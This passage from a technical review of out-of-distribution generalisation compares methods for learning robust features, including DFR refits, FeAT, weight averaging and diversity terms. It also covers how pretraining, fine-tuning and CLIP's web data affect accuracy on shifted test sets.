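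On WILDS, Chen and colleagues did run refits, using DFR where the validation data allowed it and part of the test data elsewhere. The next table compares the refit scores with those from ordinary training that starts from each set of features. The scores are average accuracy for the slides and cells, accuracy in the worst group or region for the comments and satellite images, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile for the product reviews, and an F1 score that counts every species equally for the animals.

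| Dataset | Refit, ERM features | Refit, FeAT features | No refit, ERM features | No refit, FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 95.1 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Toxic comments | 77.3 | 77.3 | 55.5 | 68.1 |
| Satellite images | 42.0 | 43.5 | 33.6 | 33.1 |
| Wild animals | 23.2 | 23.5 | 28.2 | 28.5 |
| Product reviews | 48.0 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| Cells | – | – | 30.2 | 30.7 |

After the refit, FeAT's largest lead is 1.6 points, on the satellite images, which is within the variation between runs. The differences are too small to support much of a ranking, although Chen and colleagues describe FeAT as consistently the best at learning invariant features on these datasets.

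The comments are the most informative case. FeAT raised worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points without a refit, but the score after the refit did not change, so the improvement must have come from the final layer. Group DRO achieved a similar improvement from ERM features, reaching 69.5%, and starting from FeAT features added only another 1.8 points.

On the animal and product-review data, the refitted classifiers did worse than the original ones, so their results are a poor measure of how well a classifier could do with those features. Chen and colleagues had to write a new fitting routine for both datasets because the standard one did not converge, and they found no routine that worked for the cell data.

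They also decoded the environment from the features to test whether FeAT had reduced the spurious information. The score fell from 82.2% to 79.6% on the comments, rose from 56.2% to 57.7% on the satellite images, and hardly changed on the animals. So FeAT did not consistently reduce spurious information, which is unsurprising because it is designed to add features and retain old ones.

Bonsai did less well in this comparison than in its original tests. With ordinary training on top of its features, it scored 24.2% on the cells, six points below ERM, and 74.0% on the tissue slides. Chen and colleagues shortened Bonsai's synthesis stage because longer training caused overfitting, and the two studies may also differ in other ways. Bonsai's benefit on real images seems to depend heavily on such choices.

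### Averaging weights and very large dropout

Making a prediction from the joined features of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as using one network. Averaging the networks' weights instead gives a single network of the original size. Diverse weight averaging, a 2022 method, averages the weights of networks from training runs with deliberately different settings. Zhang and Bottou accept that such methods perform well, but point out that this variety makes them unsuitable for studying what ordinary training leaves out.

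Averaging works only if the networks are compatible. If a unit detects beaks in one network and feet in another, the averaged unit may detect neither. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined when averaging succeeds by splitting training runs into branches at different times. Branches that shared enough of their early training could be averaged without raising the loss, and the strongest directions of their weight matrices agreed. Branches from separate runs had neither property. Adding random disturbances during training removed both properties together.

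This suggests that weight averaging can widen a set of features only so far. The networks being averaged have to share their most important directions, and Yunis suspects that averaging cancels the weaker directions in which they differ. The large gain from averaging in ERM++ may therefore come more from stability than from new features, though nobody tested ERM++'s features separately.

Jianyu Zhang and Léon Bottou proposed very large dropout in 2024 to get a rich set of features within one network. The method randomly switches off most of the features at each step of fine-tuning, so the classifier cannot depend on just a few. Zhang and Bottou reported better out-of-distribution accuracy than with ensembles or weight averaging. The method needs a pretrained network because training from scratch with so much dropout is practically impossible.

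### Coding-rate objectives

Another approach is to build variety into the training objective itself. Maximal coding rate reduction replaces the usual classification loss with a measure of how the features are arranged:

$$\frac12\log\det\big(I+aM\big)-\frac12\sum_{y}p_y\log\det\big(I+aM_y\big).$$

Here $M$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over all the data, $M_y$ is the same average within class $y$, and $p_y$ is the share of the data in that class. All feature vectors have length 1. The constant $a$ is the number of features divided by the square of a chosen precision. The first term is large when the features spread out in many directions, and subtracting the second favours features that occupy only a few directions within each class. The objective is meant to separate the classes while preserving variation within each one.

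Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, showed that this kind of spread does not guarantee that the extractor encodes a core feature. In their model, a core feature always matches the label, a spurious feature differs from it with probability $\delta$, and the extractor outputs two numbers. With a precision of 0.5, the objective can reach at most 0.511. An extractor that encodes only the spurious feature reaches 0.477 when $\delta$ is 1%. If the correlation then reverses, the objective stays at 0.477, but the original classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%. Requiring the same linear transformation of the features to be optimal in every environment does not exclude this extractor either.

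The proof shows that a nearly optimal score does not guarantee good features, but it does not show that training will lead to the spurious feature. When $\delta$ is above zero, the core feature scores slightly higher than the spurious one, and in this model every exact optimum allows perfect prediction.

Zhou, Bi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Waterbirds with this objective. The network correctly classified 46.8% of the test images whose background did not match the bird, and only 10.9% of waterbirds on land. They did not report results for an ERM network trained the same way. The dataset is probably part of the problem, since Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM networks also did badly on it when trained from random weights.

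### Training networks to differ from one another

Yunis tried to produce variety more directly, starting with the images of handwritten digits above cars and trucks from Shah and colleagues. After training a small network, Yunis found the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix and stacked them as the columns of a matrix $V$. The next network started from new random weights and could not use those directions, because each gradient step for a weight matrix $W$ became

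$$\nabla W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

Further rounds added more directions to $V$. At first, exchanging the digits made the network misclassify nearly every image, while exchanging the vehicles made almost no difference. In later rounds, exchanging the vehicles made it misclassify more than 60% of the images. Blocking the simple directions had forced the network to use the complex feature, though accuracy on ordinary validation images also fell.

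It is less clear whether the networks had also learned better vehicle features. Yunis joined the middle layers of five networks and trained a linear classifier on them to tell cars from trucks. It scored 65.1% with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late ones, but the late score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Much of the change may therefore be in how the networks used the vehicles.

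Yunis trained ten copies of a ResNet-18 on small ImageNet images, then fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 on their joined features.

| Features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten networks with different random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten networks with blocked directions | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with a diversity term | 35.7% |

The random ensemble beat the wide network by 4.7 points with fewer total parameters, which agrees with Zhang and Bottou's results. Blocking directions hardly improved on random seeds, probably because a network can satisfy the restriction by computing the same features in different units.

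The diversity term avoids this loophole by comparing what the networks do with a batch of images. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the centred features that two networks give to the same images. Their similarity, known as linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

$$\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F},$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The matrix $XX^\top$ records how similar each pair of images looks to the first network, and renumbering that network's units does not change it. Each new network minimised its usual loss plus a multiple of its similarity to a randomly chosen earlier network, averaged over several middle layers. The extra 5.9 points over random seeds are good evidence that ordinary runs still overlap and that training can reduce the overlap. But the test concerned new classes,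 and it did not involve a spurious feature that changed its relation to the label.

The diversity term did not help with language. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested how well they predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia. Averaging the predictions of six networks with different seeds worked better on the Wikipedia text than using one network three times as wide, but slightly worse on the stories. The six networks had a loss of 7.68 on the Wikipedia text, and five versions of the diversity term gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72. Yunis also tried rewarding disagreement between the networks' predictions, and giving more weight to words that an earlier network had predicted badly, which resembles Bonsai's discovery step. The best of these variants reached 7.65, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, so none was clearly better than using different random seeds.

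Yunis found a possible reason in the gradients of the language networks. The diversity term made these networks' features look different, but the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to those features stayed as similar as before. The networks had apparently satisfied the term without much change in how they predicted words. In the image networks, both the features and the gradients became less similar.

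The language test was also harder to pass. A loss of 7.68 means the networks gave the correct next word or word fragment a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200, so they had learned little that carried over to Wikipedia. Yunis also scored their averaged predictions directly, whereas the image test used a newly fitted linear layer that could pick out any useful feature. The language networks may therefore have learned different features that their original final layers did not use.

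## How pretraining and architecture affect the features

Most of the image networks in these comparisons started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may have supplied many of the features that seemed to come from ERM. This was largely the case on Waterbirds, where ERM training raised the DFR score only from 88.2% to 92.9%.

Izmailov and colleagues compared five starting points for a ResNet-50: random weights, supervised training on ImageNet, and three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Networks trained from random weights did far worse on Waterbirds and the satellite images, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA. Supervised pretraining was best overall, with the self-supervised methods close behind. Satellite images look very different from ImageNet photographs, so pretraining probably supplies more than features for recognising ImageNet's objects. Pretraining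 was also crucial on MultiNLI, but the choice of pretraining text mattered less.

### Better networks and better features

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite image and chest X-ray datasets, varying the architecture and the pretraining. One of the best was ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet) and fine-tuned on the standard version. After DFR it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, and a smaller ConvNeXt reached 50.6% on the satellite images. These scores are 2.8 to 9.0 points higher than the ERM-trained ResNet-50's, whereas no group-based method beat ERM by more than 1.7 points after the same refit.

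The ConvNeXt networks differ from the ResNet-50 in both architecture and pretraining, so comparing them does not separate the effects of the two. Vision transformers and convolutional networks showed no qualitative difference.

Waterbirds training helped even less after stronger pretraining. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, apparently without the extra fine-tuning, scored 94.0% before Waterbirds training and 94.3% after it. ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the Waterbirds species. On the other three image datasets, training improved every network's score. The best CelebA score was 88.3% without CelebA training and 92.2% with it. For many networks, gender also became harder to decode during CelebA training, so ERM can remove some spurious information without a special objective.

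A network's average accuracy on the training distribution predicted its DFR score well on every image dataset except the X-rays, where DFR seldom improved the original classifier. Worst-group accuracy before the refit indicated feature quality less reliably. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy before the refit, 51%, and an average accuracy of 95.45%. A ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy, probably because its final layer gave more weight to gender.

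### Weight decay and augmentation

Weight decay mostly affected the final layer. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best setting, but the highest accuracy after DFR. Some weight decay seemed to improve the features only on the satellite images. This fits the earlier finding that Group DRO needs strong regularisation, since a penalty can change how a network weights its features without improving them.

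AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, was the best augmentation method on every dataset, but training without augmentation was competitive on all of them except the X-rays. Mixup helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but lowered the DFR score on the satellite images from 42% to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending such detailed images makes the task too hard. So a poor choice of augmentation can damage the features far more than any group-based method improved them.

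### When accuracy on the training distribution misleads

The link between average accuracy and DFR scores holds across different networks, but raising one network's accuracy on the training distribution doesn't always help it on other distributions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in the WILDS tissue slides, which they report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*.

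Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds, froze everything before the final layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs. In nearly every network, as the number of epochs varied, final layers that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate on the unseen hospital. The differences were small, so they also trained sets of 24 final layers with a penalty that pushed each layer to depend on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of accuracies and made the trade-off obvious. In part of the range both accuracies rose together, but beyond a certain point, accuracy on the unseen hospital fell as accuracy on the training distribution kept rising.

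A large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result by plotting only networks trained for the same number of epochs and pooling all ten seeds, so that differences between seeds hid the trend within each network.

A linear example shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose the target equals a core feature plus noise of variance 1, and a spurious feature equals the target plus noise that also has variance 1 in training. A model that uses only the core feature has a squared error of 1 everywhere. Adding the spurious feature cuts the training error to 0.5. If the variance of the spurious feature's noise rises to 2 after a shift, the model with both features has an error of 0.75, so the spurious feature still helps. If the variance rises to 10, the error is 2.75. The ranking of the two models therefore stays the same under mild shifts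 but can reverse under severe ones.

This result is compatible with the one from Izmailov's group because each of Teney's comparisons used a single frozen extractor. The trade-off therefore came entirely from the final layer, and refitting that layer on suitable data would give every classifier in a comparison the same score. Accuracy on the training distribution can be a good guide for choosing an extractor even when it is a bad guide for choosing the classifier on top of it.

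### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

If pretraining supplies many of the useful features, further training could spoil them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing, which trains only the final layer. The table gives average accuracy over six training distributions and ten shifted test sets.

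| Method | Training distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely resemble the original data. The difference was largest for networks trained on sketches from DomainNet and tested on its photographs, clip art and paintings, where linear probing scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%.

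This happens because fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data. For example, suppose a linear extractor outputs $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ and a final layer multiplies the result by $v$. The correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has found the perfect extractor, $b_1=b_2=1$. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero.

Linear probing sets $v=1$, which is right everywhere. Fine-tuning starts from an arbitrary value, say $v=2$, and adjusts $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$. The weight $b_2$ gets no gradient and stays at 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of 3, so training ends at $v\approx1.82$ and $b_1\approx0.55$. The network now predicts

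$$x_1+1.82\,x_2,$$

which is perfect on the training data and wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero. A new final layer cannot repair this, because no multiple of $0.55x_1+x_2$ equals $x_1+x_2$. Starting from the linear probe's solution avoids the damage in this example, since $v=1$ leaves nothing to correct.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks whose test data include directions missing from the training data. The test error has a lower bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove the error. The bound grows with the distance between the final layer at initialisation and the best final layer. In their experiments, fine-tuning scored lower than linear probing (61.3% against 67.1%) even when they used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

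Direct measurements support the theory less strongly. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images almost as far, by 0.0167, whereas in the linear example features in the missing direction do not move at all. But fine-tuning after linear probing moved both sets of features only about a twentieth as far, as the theory predicts. The advantage of linear probing also depends on good pretrained features, and with weaker ones fine-tuning could do better on shifted data as well.

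### Test environments in the pretraining data

The near-copies of PACS images in LAION-400M were one sign that pretraining data can already cover a "new" environment. Yu, Zhang and colleagues looked for similar signs by comparing linear probing with fine-tuning for a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images (*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, 2023). On PACS, the results depended heavily on the test environment.

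| Test environment | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, and training on art, cartoons and sketches did not improve the network's accuracy on photographs. For the other styles, training added 14 to 31 points. This helps explain why pretrained features without fine-tuning did poorly in Rosenfeld and colleagues' control. On Office-Home, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning averaged 65.5%.

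Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, because the labels in supervised pretraining can reveal more about the test task. They also recommend testing each trained network in several new environments, which makes it harder to tune a method to a single environment. They reran ten methods with self-supervised pretraining, using MoCo-v2 for a ResNet-50 and MoCo-v3 for a vision transformer. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets for ERM and four of the other methods. SWAD averages the network's weights during training.

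| Method | ResNet-50, supervised | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | Transformer, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |

SWAD performs best in every comparison. CORAL's lead over ERM almost disappears with the transformer. The two invariance penalties, IRM and Fishr, do not beat ERM under the new protocol, so cleaner pretraining did not reveal an advantage for them.

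Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet still uses ImageNet's images. Fine-tuning now beat linear probing, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign of less leakage, but this could also mean that self-supervised features are harder to use with a linear layer. With SimCLR-v2, one of the self-supervised methods, linear probing reached only 7.5% on Office-Home, while fine-tuning reached 53.8%.

The problem is greater for CLIP, whose pretraining data come from the whole web. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from a web collection and found that CLIP still generalised well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that many other drawings and paintings remained. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images or "renditions", such as sketches and paintings, and trained classifiers to sort the rest.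 Renditions made up at least 7.9% (about 16 million images) of a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The data without near-copies of test images still contained at least 6.4% renditions.

A version of CLIP trained on 57 million images, all of them natural, did much worse on renditions than ordinary CLIP, so a large part of ordinary CLIP's apparent robustness to changes of style comes from having trained on those styles. The version trained on natural images still generalised to renditions to some extent.

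### Images that CLIP has learned poorly

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test images instead of retraining CLIP, which takes a lot of compute. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for each image and for a caption naming the correct class. This alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did.

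They called images with an alignment above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining". They also discarded images below 0.15, which often had wrong labels, and above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. The names are slightly misleading, because a poorly aligned image may well resemble pretraining data that CLIP learned poorly. The next table gives average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets.

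| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning CLIP with ERM made it almost eight points worse on images it already represented well. Kumar et al. described this kind of damage, but their remedy recovered less than a point here. CORAL, which matches features across environments, did not help either. MIRO and CLIPood did much better by keeping the network close to its pretrained state. CLIPood averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and also uses CLIP's text encoder to guide the outputs.

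Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalise. The large gap between CLIPood and training that includes the test environment supports this, but much of the gap comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita. On its poorly aligned animal pictures, CLIPood reached 19.9%, while training with the test environment reached 83.2%. Without Terra Incognita, the average gap is 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones. The methods also beat ERM by up to ten points on poorly aligned images, perhaps because some pretrained knowledge transfers even there. None of these figures measures the extractor separately from the final layer.

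### Changing less of the network

By 2025, much of the work on CLIP aimed to limit the damage from fine-tuning. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the ordinary ERM loss but updated only weights with large gradients in every training environment, excluding those whose gradients varied most between environments. Average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets was 76.4%, compared with 72.2% for fine-tuning all 86 million weights of the same CLIP network.

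Most of the improvement seems to come from training fewer parameters, regardless of how they are selected. On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, the method averaged 88.2% while updating at most a few thousand weights. LoRA, which trains small additions to a frozen network without using environments, averaged 87.4%, and full ERM fine-tuning averaged 85.0%. But training fewer parameters is not always enough, because Adapter, which is similar to LoRA, reached only 81.6%.

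Forcing CLIP's features to be invariant across environments can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Applying an invariance loss to the whole encoder gave worse results than standard fine-tuning. Their own method worked better than the invariance loss. It trains the encoder to represent an image's style and discourages only the classification output from depending on that style. It helped most on the datasets that differed most from ImageNet.

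They also tried to make CLIP "forget" DomainNet, as a simple substitute for an unseen environment. This lowered its accuracy on sketches from 57.9% to 45.5% and on ImageNet from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the forgetting was incomplete and extended beyond DomainNet.

### Linear classifiers on frozen CLIP and DINO features

The simplest way to avoid damaging pretrained features is to freeze them. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this on PACS with CLIP and with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are image networks pretrained without captions. They fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features from the pooled training environments, which is ERM for the final layer alone. In a second version, the classifier also received a short description of each image's style, such as "a pencil sketch".

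| Frozen network | ERM | ERM with style description |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2, ViT-S/14 | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3, ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| DINOv3, ViT-L/16 | 95.4% | 96.2% |

With the largest CLIP network, a plain linear classifier scores 98.6%, matching PromptStyler, the best published method in the comparison. OOD methods therefore have almost no room to improve on this score. But the result is weak evidence of generalisation to new styles, because CLIP's pretraining data probably covered all four styles.

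Even when the features are frozen, the final layer can cause errors. Using features from the middle-sized DINOv3 network, an ERM classifier trained on the other three styles reached 79.6% on photographs. Adding the style description raised this to 90.8%. Both classifiers used the same image features, so those features already contained much of the information the first classifier missed.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest why pooled ERM is hard to beat on such datasets. Knowing the environment cannot reduce the lowest possible error if the same rule gives the best prediction in every environment. This should be the case when the task is to recognise a horse in any style, for example. Knowing the environment can then help only if the classifier is too limited to represent that rule. This is consistent with the smaller gains for larger networks.

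When the right answer depends on the environment, a model can need information about the environment as well as good features. Suppose the best prediction is always at least $\gamma$ more probable than the runner-up, and the best rules for two randomly drawn environments give different answers on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Information about the environment then lowers the error by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$, or 10 percentage points if $\gamma=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.4$. In a sentiment dataset where annotators often disagreed about the same sentence, fine-tuning the language model BERT with ERM gave 49.1% accuracy, and IRM, Group DRO and CORAL did no better. Adding the annotator's age, background and other details to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. Better features of the sentence alone could not have achieved this, because the same sentence had different correct labels.

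Zhu's group did not test IRM or Group DRO on the frozen CLIP and DINO features. Grunenwald and colleagues got gains from IRM on frozen DistilBERT features, which suggests that such methods could also improve the final layer on CLIP and DINO features, if the unstable feature can be identified from the training environments.
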